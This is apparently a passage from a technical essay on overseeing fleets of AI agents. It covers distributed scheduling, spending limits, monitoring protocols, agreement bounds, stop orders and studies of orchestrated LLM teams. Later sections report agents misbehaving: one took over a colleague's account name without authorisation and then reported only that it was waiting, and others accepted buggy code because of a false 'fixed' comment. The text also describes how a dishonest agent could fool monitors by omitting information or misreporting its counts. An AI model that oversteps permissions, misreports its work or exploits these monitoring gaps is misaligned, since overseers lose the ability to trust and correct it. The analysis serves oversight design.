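| Start all of a job's tasks at the same moment | No support |
| Fit tasks of different sizes together to fill each machine | No support |
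| Give each user a fixed share of the cluster | Each machine divides its own capacity, so shares fluctuate over short periods |
| Run urgent tasks first | Each machine orders its own queue, so a less urgent task may start earlier elsewhere |
| Stop a running task to make room for an urgent one | No support |
| Prevent a scheduler from sending too many probes | No safeguard |

Some of these matter only for efficiency, but the first has a close parallel in oversight. An operator might want to keep an agent that reads confidential files off any machine where another agent can send email. If two Sparrow schedulers each placed one of these agents, both could end up on the same machine, because neither scheduler has information about the other's job.

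Fixed shares work fairly well without a central scheduler. In one test, two users had equal shares of a cluster that could run 400 tasks, and one of them changed its demand every ten seconds. Sparrow adjusted quickly and deviated only slightly from the correct shares. If every machine gives a user half of its capacity, the user gets half of the cluster, and no machine has to track the total.

A fixed limit on total spending is harder to enforce. Suppose 100 agents may together spend at most $1,000 an hour. The operator could give each agent its own limit of $10, but then an agent that needs $15 has to stop even if the other 99 have spent nothing. Or the agents could share reports of their spending. If all 100 read that the fleet has spent $990 and each then spends $10, the total reaches $1,990, although any one of them spending $10 would have stayed within the limit. More frequent reports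 make this less likely but can't rule it out unless the agents take turns to spend.

A shared counter solves the problem by approving each payment before it happens. This brings back a central component, but one that holds no information about tasks and assigns none. The counter could also release money in blocks of $5, so that an agent contacts it only after using up a block. The fleet could then never spend more than $1,000, and if the counter failed, agents could keep working until their blocks ran out, but some money would sit unused with agents that don't need it.

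Ousterhout and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for broken machines, which Sparrow doesn't handle because every scheduler with a reservation on one would have to find out about the failure. A central store would keep a list of working machines and periodically send it to all the schedulers. An overseer would also want such a list, because a stop order has to reach every machine that might be running an agent.

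Tracing tasks also becomes harder. A Sparrow scheduler keeps a record of which machines took its tasks, but it does not save that record to disk, so the record is lost if the scheduler crashes. With work stealing, a task may pass through several processors before it finishes. An investigator cannot reconstruct its path unless each one logs what it took and from where.

### What the overseer gains

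No single failure stops the assignment of work in either design. When Ousterhout and colleagues shut down one of Sparrow's ten schedulers during a test, its users switched to another in less than 120 milliseconds, and only two queries had tasks in progress at the time. Borg typically takes about ten seconds to replace its master. Sparrow recovers faster partly because it does not reconstruct what the lost scheduler was doing. The application must resubmit unfinished jobs, which for agents creates the same risk of double payment as in Borg.

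An attacker who captures Borg's master could redirect or kill every task in the cell, while one who captures a Sparrow scheduler controls only the jobs that users send to it. That attacker could still send harmful tasks to any worker or crowd out other jobs with extra probes. Ousterhout and colleagues consider this acceptable inside a company that trusts all its schedulers. In other settings, they suggest authenticating schedulers and limiting their rates. Work stealing has a comparable weakness, because a captured processor could keep claiming to be idle and collect other processors' tasks and the data in them. Agents with different owners would need more protection than either design offers, and might bid for tasks instead.

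Each machine can also enforce rules on its own. In another Sparrow test, a low-priority user submitted 1.75 times as much work as the whole cluster could handle. The median response time for a high-priority user rose only from 106 to 141 milliseconds, because every machine put the high-priority user's tasks first in its own queue. A ban on deleting backups could work the same way, since a machine can check whether a deletion is allowed without information about the rest of the fleet. Like the Borglet's memory limit, such a rule would still apply if every scheduler failed. Changing it is slower, because the new version has to reach every machine, and any machine that misses the update will keep applying the old one.

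Sparrow can also run inside a centrally managed cluster. It does not start the long-running programs that carry out its tasks, so a cluster manager such as Omega can start them and decide which machines Sparrow may use. This gives an operator another way to limit the whole fleet. If the manager gives the password for a customer database to only 50 machines, and each runs one agent at a time, at most 50 agents can use the database at once. Sparrow's schedulers can restrict a job to machines with a particular feature, so they could send database tasks only to those 50. The limit would hold even if a scheduler failed to apply this restriction, because agents on other machines would not have the password.

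## How many messages it takes to watch a fleet

Even when only 50 agents can access a customer database, an overseer needs messages from the agents or the systems they use to learn what the agents do with the data. The number of messages depends mostly on what the overseer wants to learn and how many machines might be faulty. It depends much less on which component assigns the tasks, so an operator can add a monitor to a fleet with or without a dispatcher.

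### Counting with a coordinator

*Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, 2008) sets out a general form of this problem. Events occur at *k* sites, and each site can exchange messages with a central machine, the coordinator. The coordinator must track a figure for all events so far, such as their total number, using as little communication as possible. It assigns no tasks. In a fleet, the events could be the agents' actions, and each site could be an agent or the gateway through which it acts.

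In *The continuous distributed monitoring model* (Cormode, 2013), the coordinator's figure has to be right at every moment. Polling would have to be constant, so the sites decide when to report instead. The paper assumes that sending every observation to the centre would take too much communication, so the coordinator keeps an estimate within a fraction ε of the true figure. If ε is 0.1, the estimate is never more than 10 per cent out.

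For a simple count, each site can report its own total whenever that total has grown by a factor of 1 + ε since its last report. The coordinator adds up the latest reports. Each one is too low by a factor of at most 1 + ε, so the sum is too. Since a site's count grows by at least that factor between reports, a site with *n* events sends at most

1 + log *n* / log(1 + ε)

reports. Suppose that 1,000 agents take 100,000 actions each. At one action every six seconds, this takes about a week. With ε = 0.1, each site sends at most 121 reports, so the coordinator receives at most 121,000 instead of 100 million. A master that handed out the same work in tasks of 100 actions would need about two million messages for the requests and replies.

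The reports become rarer as the counts grow. An agent that has taken 90,000 actions can take almost 9,000 more, which is 15 hours of activity, before its site reports again. A sudden change in its behaviour would barely affect the estimate. If the operator restarts the count every day, the longest gap between reports falls to about two hours and the fleet sends at most about 700,000 reports a week.

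The simple method needs on the order of (*k*/ε) log *N* messages, where *N* is the total number of events, and Yi and Zhang proved that every deterministic method needs at least that order. Huang, Yi and Zhang (2011), in *Randomized Algorithms for Tracking Distributed Count, Frequencies, and Ranks*, reduced this to the order of (√*k*/ε) log *N* by making the reports random. After each event, a site sends its current count with a small probability *p*. The coordinator adds 1/*p* − 1 to the last count it received, to allow for the events that have probably happened since. Some sites' estimates are then too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel and each estimate can be less precise. As the total grows, *p* can fall.

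The full saving requires *k* to be no more than 1/ε². At ε = 0.1 the limit is 100 sites, so the fleet of 1,000 is too large, but at ε = 0.01 the limit is 10,000. At that precision the simple method could need 1.16 million reports over the week, while random reporting would need about 36,000, plus some tens of thousands of messages to keep *p* up to date. However, random reporting does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate. At any given moment, the estimate is within 2 per cent with a probability of at least three quarters. Running several copies and taking the median makes large errors rarer, but each copy adds messages.

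### What a count leaves out

These methods assume that the sites report honestly. If an agent that reports its own actions stops reporting, the coordinator keeps using its last count, so the agent looks idle. A payment service that counts the payments it carries out is a better source, because an agent cannot change that count by misreporting.

*A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting* (Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer, 2025) demonstrates a further weakness of random reporting with an attack. The attacker can see the coordinator's estimate and choose where the next event happens. They send events to one site until the estimate changes, which reveals that the site has just reported. The coordinator has now added 1/*p* − 1 to its estimate for later events that have not happened. The attacker sends no more events to that site and repeats the process at the next, so the surplus builds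 up until the estimate is badly wrong. Even without an attacker, a dispatcher that used the estimate to decide which agents get work would also break the assumption behind Huang and colleagues' proof.

Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy in which a site sends only a signal, with no count, and the coordinator adds 1/*p* to its total for each signal. From time to time, the sites' exact counts correct the total. All signals have the same effect, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing which site gets an event, even if they can read every message. The number of messages is of the same order as before. The simple method doesn't need this remedy because it doesn't use randomness. But the analysis assumes that the attacker controls only the events, and neither method can handle a site that sends false reports.

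Even if the sites report honestly, the total number of actions may not be the figure an overseer needs. Huang and colleagues also show how to count each kind of action separately with the same order of messages, but the permitted error for each kind is a fraction ε of *all* actions. With 100 million actions and ε = 0.01, the margin is a million, so the deletion of a few thousand backups could go unnoticed. If the margin were a fraction of each kind's own count, the sites would have to report every action whenever no two actions were of the same kind.

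*Tight Bounds for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (2011) covers richer statistics such as quantiles and entropy, a measure of how evenly events are spread over different kinds. For some statistics, the least communication needed to track them is unclear. One example is the sum of the squared frequencies, which rises when a few kinds of action dominate. Its minimum was still an open problem according to *Simple and Optimal Algorithms for Heavy Hitters and Frequency Moments in Distributed Models* (2025).

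For rare and dangerous actions, reporting each one is simpler. If one action in 10,000 is a payment or a deletion, the week's work produces 10,000 reports. The gateway only has to recognise the type of action. Harmful actions that look ordinary are harder to find, because someone or something has to read their content.

The network could easily carry that content for a fleet of this size. The 100 million actions amount to about 167 a second, while Google's experimental Kubernetes cluster handled 13,000 status updates a second. At 2,000 bytes per action, the monitor would receive about a third of a megabyte each second. Reading it all is much harder. If an AI reviewer needs two seconds per action, as in the first section's example, 333 reviewers would have to work continuously to keep up with 1,000 agents. The coordinator model was developed partly for sensor networks, where sending messages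 itself uses scarce resources. With AI agents, its main benefit is reducing how much the overseer has to examine.

Random sampling is useful for finding habits but very unreliable for finding isolated acts. According to Huang and colleagues, a sample of about 1/ε² events is enough to estimate how often each kind of action occurs, probably to within a fraction ε of all actions. For ε = 0.01, that means about 10,000 complete actions. If one action in 1,000 breaks a rule, the sample will contain about ten violations, but a single harmful action among the 100 million has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in it.

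Monitoring also detects events only after they happen. The fleet from the previous section is allowed to spend $1,000 an hour. With ε = 0.1, an alarm set at an estimate of $909 would sound by the time the total reached $1,000, provided that the payments were small. However, this relies on the model's assumption that every report arrives before the next event. Even then, a single payment of $5,000 would break the limit before the alarm sounded, so a firm limit still needs the shared counter.

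### Averaging without a centre

Nodes can also compute a total among themselves. *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information* (Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke, 2003) describes a method that uses gossip, in which nodes repeatedly pass information to others chosen at random. Each node holds a sum, which starts as its own count, and a weight, which starts at 1. In every round, each node keeps half of both numbers, sends the other half to a random node, and then adds whatever it has received. Its estimate of the average is its sum divided by its weight.

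Suppose two nodes have counts of 100 and 0, and each sends half its sum and half its weight to the other. After one round, both have a sum of 50 and a weight of 1, so both have the correct average. With more nodes this takes longer, but the total sum and total weight stay the same, and repeated mixing brings every node's ratio of sum to weight towards the average. Multiplying the average by the number of nodes gives the fleet's total.

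For *n* nodes, the gossip method takes on the order of log *n* rounds and *n* log *n* messages. *Optimal Gossip-Based Aggregate Computation* (2010) states that no gossip method can use fewer rounds than that order, and describes a version that needs only *n* log log *n* messages. With 1,000 nodes, the original method sends 1,000 messages per round, so one average takes 20,000 messages if 20 rounds give enough precision. A centre that polls every node needs only 2,000, or 3,000 if it also sends everyone the result.

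The counts change while the agents work, so the nodes have to repeat the process. Running it once a minute for a week would take about 200 million messages, twice as many as reporting every action to a coordinator. In return, the operator gets a total that every node holds and that does not depend on any one machine.

Gossip handles faults poorly, though. A lost message removes part of the sum and part of the weight, which shifts every later estimate. A dishonest site in the coordinator model can falsify only its own count, but a dishonest gossip node can do more damage because it also handles shares of other nodes' counts. It could, for instance, pass on their weights but set their sums to zero.

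### Agreement when nodes may be faulty

Some decisions need exact agreement. If half of a fleet stops and the other half continues, a shared database may end up in a worse state than if all the agents had done the same thing. Suppose one node sends the order, either "stop" or "continue", and up to *t* of the *n* nodes may be faulty, possibly including the sender. Faulty nodes may crash, lose messages or lie. All working nodes must make the same decision, and if the sender is working, they must follow its order. Computer scientists call this task Byzantine broadcast.

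Dolev and Reischuk (1982), in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*, proved that in the worst case the working nodes have to send at least

max{(*n* − 1)/2, (1 + *t*/2)²}

messages. This holds even if nodes can sign their messages, so that nobody can forge or alter them. With 1,000 nodes of which 300 may be faulty, the bound is 151², or 22,801.

The proof relies on the possibility that faulty nodes cut another node off. A node that receives no messages still has to either continue or stop. Suppose that most nodes would continue in that case, and that the order is to stop. Suppose also that 151 of these nodes, not including the sender, are mildly faulty. Each ignores the first 150 messages it gets from the other 849 nodes, and none sends messages to any of the other 150 faulty nodes. The 849 are all working, so they have to stop.

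Now suppose the 849 send one member of the group, node X, at most 150 messages. X ignores them all, so it behaves exactly like a working node that receives nothing. In a second case, X works properly, but the nodes that should send it those messages are faulty and don't. At most 300 nodes are then faulty: the other 150 in the group and up to 150 senders. The remaining working nodes receive the same messages as before, so they stop. X receives nothing and continues, which breaks the agreement. To rule this out, the 849 must send each of the 151 nodes at least 151 messages. If most nodes would stop when they receive nothing, the same argument works with an order to continue.

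The table compares this cost with other ways for 1,000 nodes to reach a common answer.

| Method | Messages |
|---|---|
| A trusted centre polls every node and receives its reply | 2,000 |
| Gossip averaging for 20 rounds, with no faulty nodes | 20,000 |
| Agreement with up to 300 faulty nodes and signed messages | At least 22,801 |
| Agreement with up to 300 faulty nodes and no signatures | At least 75,250 |
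| Every node sends its decision to every other node | 999,000 |

The figures for agreement are minimums, and real methods can need far more. One method that Dolev and Reischuk describe uses up to 180,600 messages for 601 nodes, with signatures and up to 300 faults. Civit, Dzulfikar and Gilbert (2023), in *Byzantine consensus is Θ(n^2)*, showed that nodes can reach agreement with communication proportional to the square of their number, even if message delays are unpredictable for a time, as long as fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty.

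The bound applies even without an attacker. *Byzantine agreement needs quadratic messages* (2019), a Decentralized Thoughts blog post, notes that the same argument works if faulty nodes merely lose messages, which an overloaded network could cause. The post gives a slightly simpler bound of (*t*/2)², or 22,500 messages here.

Even a weaker kind of agreement requires a number of messages that grows with the square of the number of faults. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) examines a version in which the proposals matter only if every node is working and all propose the same thing. Otherwise, the nodes may settle on either answer, provided that the working ones agree. This version takes at least *t*²/32 messages in the worst case, or about 2,800 for 300 faults. The paper also shows that every other non-trivial agreement problem takes at least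 that many.

A problem is trivial in this sense if one answer is always acceptable, because every node can then choose that answer without sending a message. For example, if stopping is always acceptable, the agents in a fleet can all stop without exchanging messages, but they would also stop when nothing was wrong.

Most of the messages are needed to get the outcome to every node. Lewis-Pye (2026), in *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication*, separated the messages that settle the outcome from those that spread it. If a small fraction of working nodes may end up with the wrong answer, on the order of *n* log *n* messages are enough. For 1,000 nodes with 300 faulty, that fraction must be less than about 3.3 per cent, so up to 33 working nodes could miss a stop order. In Lewis-Pye's method for correcting them, every node sends its answer to every other node and follows the majority,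 which takes more messages than any other row in the table.

All these bounds apply to deterministic methods. Randomised methods can use far fewer messages, for instance by choosing a small committee at random to make the decision. They lose this advantage if an attacker can take over nodes during the process and delete messages those nodes have already sent.

An operator with a single fleet has a simpler option, because the quadratic number of messages depends on how many of the *deciding* machines may be faulty. Five well-protected machines could decide on a stop order, and each agent could obey any order signed by three of them. If at most two of the five are faulty, no false order can get three signatures. The five machines would send 5,000 messages to deliver their signed orders to all 1,000 agents, plus a few among themselves. Faulty agents might still ignore the order, but they could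 also ignore one agreed on by all 1,000 nodes.

### Taking a consistent snapshot

An overseer may also want to know the state of the whole fleet, including messages in transit between agents. Without a shared clock, the agents cannot all record their state at the same instant, and badly timed records can be misleading. Suppose agent A records its budget of $100 and then transfers $40 to agent B, which had nothing. If B records its balance after the money arrives, the two records add up to $140.

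In 1985 Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, showed how to avoid this without pausing the work. Their method uses markers, special messages with no effect on the work itself:

1. One agent records its state and then sends a marker to every agent it can message, before it sends anything else.
2. When another agent receives its first marker, it records its own state, notes that nothing is in transit on that connection, and sends out markers in the same way.
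3. On each of its other incoming connections, it records the messages that arrive after it recorded its state and before the marker on that connection.

In the example, A sends the marker before the $40, so the marker reaches B first. B therefore records a balance of zero, and the total is $100. The method assumes that connections lose no messages and deliver them in order.

A marker-based snapshot needs one marker for each direction of each connection. For 1,000 agents, that means 2,000 markers if they communicate only through a central hub, or 999,000 if every agent can message every other directly. In both cases, someone also has to collect the records, which may include each agent's files and conversation.

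The snapshot may show a state that the fleet was never in, but Chandy and Lamport proved that the fleet could have passed through that state on the way from its state at the start of the recording to its state at the end. This makes snapshots reliable for stable properties, which remain true once they become true, such as a deadlock, in which agents wait for each other indefinitely. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the fleet is deadlocked when the recording ends. If it shows none, there was none when the recording began, but one may have formed since.

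A snapshot can establish that a password has leaked, because a leaked password stays leaked. But many of the conditions an overseer worries about are not stable. Two agents might hold write access to the same file for a few seconds, and a snapshot could miss this or show an overlap that never occurred. A lock that admits one agent to the file at a time would prevent the overlap.

### Finding out whether the fleet has stopped

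Confirming that a group of agents has finished its work can take a surprising number of messages. Every agent may report that it is idle while a message that will set one of them to work again is still on its way. Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, proved that detecting the end can require at least as many control messages as the work used. If agents exchange 50,000 messages during a project, confirming that it is over takes at least 50,000 more in the worst case.

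Once the work has ended, some node has to send a control message without receiving one first, or nobody would find out. But that node can't always tell whether the other nodes have finished, so it must sometimes send its message too early, before more work arrives. Chandy and Misra construct a case in which this happens so often that there are at least as many control messages as work messages.

The basic master-worker scheme has the same message overhead, but it is easy to overlook because the replies also carry the results. The master can detect that the job is finished once every assignment has been answered. This fails when workers create tasks for each other, as AI agents do when they start sub-agents without notifying the orchestrator.

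Confirming an emergency stop can take fewer messages than detecting that agents have finished on their own. If agents ignore all requests to work after they receive the stop order, none of them can start again, so the overseer needs only 1,000 orders and 1,000 acknowledgements. The list of agents must be complete, and each agent must stop creating sub-agents before it acknowledges the order. An agent might also acknowledge the order and keep working, so it is safer to get confirmation from the systems that run the agents.

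A missing acknowledgement is harder to interpret, because the agent may have crashed or may still be working behind a broken connection. According to Chandy and Misra, no exchange of messages can establish that a machine has failed unless there is a known limit on how slow machines and messages can be. They also proved that one machine cannot always track another's changing state exactly, because it must be uncertain at the moment of the change. Expiring permits, like the five-minute ones suggested for Borg, avoid both problems if the systems that carry out an agent's actions check the expiry time themselves. Five minutes after the last renewal, the overseer can be sure that those systems will accept nothing more from the agent, whether or not it has replied.

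## Central and peer coordination compared on language-model agents

The counts, markers and stop orders in the previous section have fixed meanings, so the number of messages is a fair measure of their overhead. Language-model agents mostly send each other prose, which one model has to write and another has to interpret, and a message can mislead even if it arrives intact. Only experiments can establish whether such agents work better through an orchestrator or as peers.

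*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) compares five designs using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one of six sets of tasks. All designs used the same prompts and tools.

| Design | Who may message whom | Turns per task | Coordination overhead | Tasks solved |
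|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents each send a result to an aggregator | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Three agents all message each other | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator and three workers, but no worker messages another | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised design, plus some messages between workers | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

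In the independent design, the aggregator joins the three results without comparing them. In the decentralised design, the agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer by consensus. In the centralised design, the orchestrator checks the workers' results before combining them, over at most five rounds.

A turn is one step of reasoning and response by an agent. Overhead here means extra turns, so for the centralised design it is (27.7 − 7.2)/7.2, or 285 per cent.

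Kim and colleagues meant to give every design the same amount of computation, so that a team could not win just by working for longer, but it is unclear how well they succeeded. Their settings allow a single agent at most 10 steps, whereas the decentralised team can take 27 and the centralised team's workers can take 45. Centralised teams also solved about as many tasks as single agents but less than a third as many per thousand tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so the two cannot have used the same number of tokens. Any imbalance favoured the teams, which makes their gains over a single agent less impressive and their losses more serious.

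### Why the hub was no cheaper

Using a central orchestrator saved no messages over peer debate in this study, even though an orchestrator's workers do not have to talk to each other. Kim and colleagues count *r* × *n* message exchanges for an orchestrator that runs *r* rounds with *n* workers, and *d* × *n* for *n* peers that debate for *d* rounds. Both totals grow in proportion to *n*, so they differ only in the number of rounds. Three agents that debate for three rounds use 9 exchanges, while an orchestrator with three workers may use up to 15 in five rounds.

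In practice, decentralised teams sent 0.41 messages per turn and centralised teams 0.39, or about 11 messages per task for both. In centralised teams, the orchestrator also needs its own turns to read the workers' reports and decide what to do next.

The formula for debate counts each agent's contribution once per round, however many others read it. If every copy counts as a message, as in the previous section, a round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages among peers and 2*n* through a hub. With three agents, the team size in the experiment, both come to six, so a hub has no advantage in messages. With ten, peers need 90 messages and a hub needs 20. The experiment's overhead figures are therefore weak evidence about larger fleets.

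### Results by task

The next table shows how much better or worse each kind of team did than a single agent, as a relative change. On the finance questions, for instance, a single agent got 34.9 per cent of answers right and centralised teams got 63.1 per cent, an increase of 80.8 per cent.

| Tasks | Solved by a single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
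| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6% | +1.7% |

Peers did better than the hub on four of the six sets, and the hub did better on finance and software. Most of these differences are small. The software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per configuration, so any one model's score could be off by about 20 percentage points.

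The type of task mattered far more than the choice between central and peer coordination. Financial questions divide naturally. One worker can read the regulatory news, another the company's filings, and a third can look at its operations, while a single agent has to do these in turn and runs out of steps. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent making a wall of diorite looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and finished in three turns. A centralised team assigned one worker to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third worker's job was necessary, because the recipe takes one look-up and every agent can already see the inventory.

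### What the error figures compare

In the study, centralised teams amplified errors 4.4 times compared with a single agent, hybrid teams 5.1 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, and independent teams, whose agents never communicate, 17.2 times. Centralised teams therefore had a 1.8-fold advantage over decentralised teams, which is weaker support for central oversight than their 3.9-fold advantage over independent teams.

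The figures also measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the text of execution traces. They cannot be ratios of failed tasks, because a single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the time and no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often. For failed tasks, the study gives ratios of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the first table imply even smaller ratios of 1.18 for independent teams, 1.01 for centralised ones and 0.98 for decentralised ones. By this measure, decentralised teams failed slightly less often than centralised ones.

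In a regression on all 260 configurations, amplification had no significant independent effect on success. This is weak evidence either way, because the regression can barely separate the effects of amplification, overhead and the other coordination measures. Each design has only one value for each measure, which is used for all six sets of tasks.

Breaking errors down by type gives a more useful comparison of centralised and decentralised teams. Agents left out information they needed from earlier in the task 8.3 per cent of the time in centralised teams, 11.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 24.1 per cent in independent ones. Contradiction rates were 9.1, 11.5 and 16.8 per cent respectively. The rate of numerical errors was 18.3 per cent in both centralised and decentralised teams.

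The orchestrator therefore catches somewhat more errors than the debating peers do, and both catch many more than an aggregator that is not allowed to compare results. The orchestrator and the peers both check the work before it becomes the answer. Kim and colleagues did not test independent agents with a separate checker that assigns no tasks, so their results support checking but do not establish that the checker must also be the dispatcher.

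### How far the results reach

The main experiments used three agents, or three workers and an orchestrator. A side test used up to nine agents with two of Google's models, and the weaker model's teams performed best with seven. A fleet of hundreds is far outside this range. The coding fleets in the next section are closer to that size, but they were not controlled experiments.

Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict how well a given team would do. It explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results it was not fitted to. It is better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87 per cent of held-out configurations. They then tested it on web browsing with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The formula predicted that the hybrid design would do best with all three models, but it did best with none of them. The hub and peer designs tied when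 using GPT-5.2, the peer design won with Gemini 3 Pro, and the hub won with Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so even the direction of such small differences may have changed.

The paper's best-known rule is that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The rule held in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks, but decentralised teams still improved results on office work, where single agents solved 62.9 per cent. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. Its strictest test supports the unsurprising finding that teams do better on tasks that are easy for single agents, but the interaction that would show teams losing their advantage on such tasks is not significant (*p* = 0.105).

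The most important limit for oversight is that all the errors were ordinary mistakes, and no agent was trying to hide anything or exceed its permissions. An orchestrator that compares three honest reports has a fair chance of noticing that one is wrong. But if a worker deliberately leaves out something the other two don't know about, the reports will not conflict.

### When the orchestrator is the weak point

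A hub can catch workers' mistakes only if it works properly itself. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failed tasks in four systems that each used GPT-4o as the orchestrator. They attributed 67.7 per cent of the failures to the orchestrator, which had, for instance, planned badly or sent a task to the wrong worker, and the rest to the workers. In a system that answered questions from retrieved documents, the orchestrator's share reached 79 per cent, and the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports.

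These shares probably overstate how many failures the orchestrator causes. When a worker fails, a good orchestrator changes the plan to make up for it. If it then loses track under the extra load, the failure is attributed to the orchestrator, although a worker caused it.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues had many models each direct seven workers through artificial tasks with known intermediate answers. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 44 per cent of the tasks. They also measured faithfulness, which is how accurately a model understood and used the workers' reports without making things up. Every model scored between 58 and 70 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97 for detecting and recovering from workers' errors but only 66 for faithfulness, so a model that manages workers well may still misunderstand their reports.

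More reasoning made some orchestrators perform worse. When Zhu and colleagues switched GPT-5 from a high to a low reasoning setting, it used about 69 per cent fewer tokens and the share of correct steps rose from 25 to 30 per cent. They attribute this to the model's own long reasoning crowding out the workers' reports. If they are right, making the orchestrator reason longer about each assignment could reduce accuracy as well as speed, and a slower orchestrator also saturates with fewer workers.

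Using a stronger model as the orchestrator may not help either. Kim and colleagues built web-browsing teams from a strong and a weak model made by the same company. For all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers. With Anthropic's models, the first arrangement scored 42 per cent and the second 37 per cent. This seems to conflict with the idea that most failures come from the orchestrator, though the two studies used different tasks, and a strong worker may make sense of a poor instruction.

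A hub can also lose correct information. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, cite an earlier study in which at least one agent had the right answer to 95.5 per cent of a set of science questions, but the orchestrated team answered only 87.4 per cent correctly. In a small experiment of their own, they planted faults in a chain of calculations carried out by three Claude models. The models always recovered when a tool broke, because they could do the calculation without it, but they never recovered from corrupted context, and the error spread to every later stage. Retrying did not help because it started from the same corrupted context.

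### Faulty agents and lost messages

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deliberately made one agent in a team unreliable. Without the other agents knowing, they either rewrote its instructions so that it would introduce subtle errors or inserted errors into its messages. Across six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and tasks from programming to translation, average performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 per cent in flat teams and 23.7 per cent in chains.

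In the hierarchical teams, a higher-level agent usually saw several answers to the same question, so it could reject a bad one. In a chain, each agent received only what the one before it had passed on. The main test is limited evidence for hierarchy, though, because the faulty agent was always one that did the work, such as a debater, and never the judge above it.

Huang and colleagues tested on a smaller scale what happens when the fault is higher up. A two-agent programming team scored 29.3 when the agent writing the code was faulty and 25.3 when the agent giving the instructions was. A simulated software company scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. The agent taking instructions had trouble recognising that they were bad, because its role was to follow them. Neither team was hierarchical, so the test doesn't show how much damage a corrupted judge would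 do.

A much larger experiment on damaged communication had the opposite result. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams more than 29,000 times while losing, delaying or corrupting messages between agents. Flat teams still completed 53.0 per cent of the affected tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for chains and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical teams.

Nearly all of the difference between the designs arose where an agent hands its evidence to the agent that verifies the result or makes the decision. If that message was lost, a flat team could often get the evidence by another route, while the other two designs had no other route. Faults at earlier points affected all three designs about equally. Changing the model rescued at most 4.5 per cent of failed runs, whereas changing to a flat team rescued 19 to 27 per cent.

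The two studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest. The hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested coped with a faulty worker because other workers had worked on the same question, while the ones that Zhou and colleagues tested failed when the only copy of the evidence was lost. In both cases the agents needed a second source of information, which a hierarchy may or may not provide. An operator could add one to a centralised fleet by giving each important task to two workers, or by letting the verifier read the original files as well as the worker's message.

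Huang and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't change the team's structure. They added an inspector, an agent that intercepts every message and corrects errors but assigns no work. In a three-agent chain, a faulty programmer agent had cut the score on a coding test from 76.2 to 43.3, and adding the inspector raised it to 74.4. When they also told every agent to challenge the others' work, the score reached 75.0.

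### Relying on the orchestrator's account

An overseer who reads only the orchestrator's account is reading a description of the workers' own descriptions of what they did.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how information can be lost at the first step. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. An orchestrator that passed on these reports would have told the overseer about a delay but not about the unauthorised account change.

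Wang and colleagues then used Claude to read the complete records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the 95 runs, but no response removed the error. The sample included only failed runs, so these figures do not measure how often agents catch their mistakes in time. They do mean that an orchestrator can have access to a warning and still omit it from its report.

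The final answer may not even come from the orchestrator. In 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with one orchestrator and four workers, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. To an overseer, it would have looked like any other answer. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a simple text search. The people who had earlier labelled the runs had mostly blamed one of the workers.

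Of the failures that Zhou and colleagues could fully trace, 20.7 per cent produced no immediate sign of trouble. This rose to 76.2 per cent when part of a message's content was missing, because the rest still read like a normal message. Reassuring text can also hide a fault. Huang and colleagues describe agents that rejected faulty code but accepted it once it carried a comment that the bug had been corrected. All six systems were vulnerable to this trick. An orchestrator that summarised such a comment for an overseer would pass on the assurance without detecting that it was false.

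An overseer can still use the orchestrator's account to decide where to look first, but needs a way to check it. For *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers who debug multi-agent systems. The developers wanted summaries for an overview, but for diagnosis they wanted the original logs, with each agent's inputs, outputs and actions.

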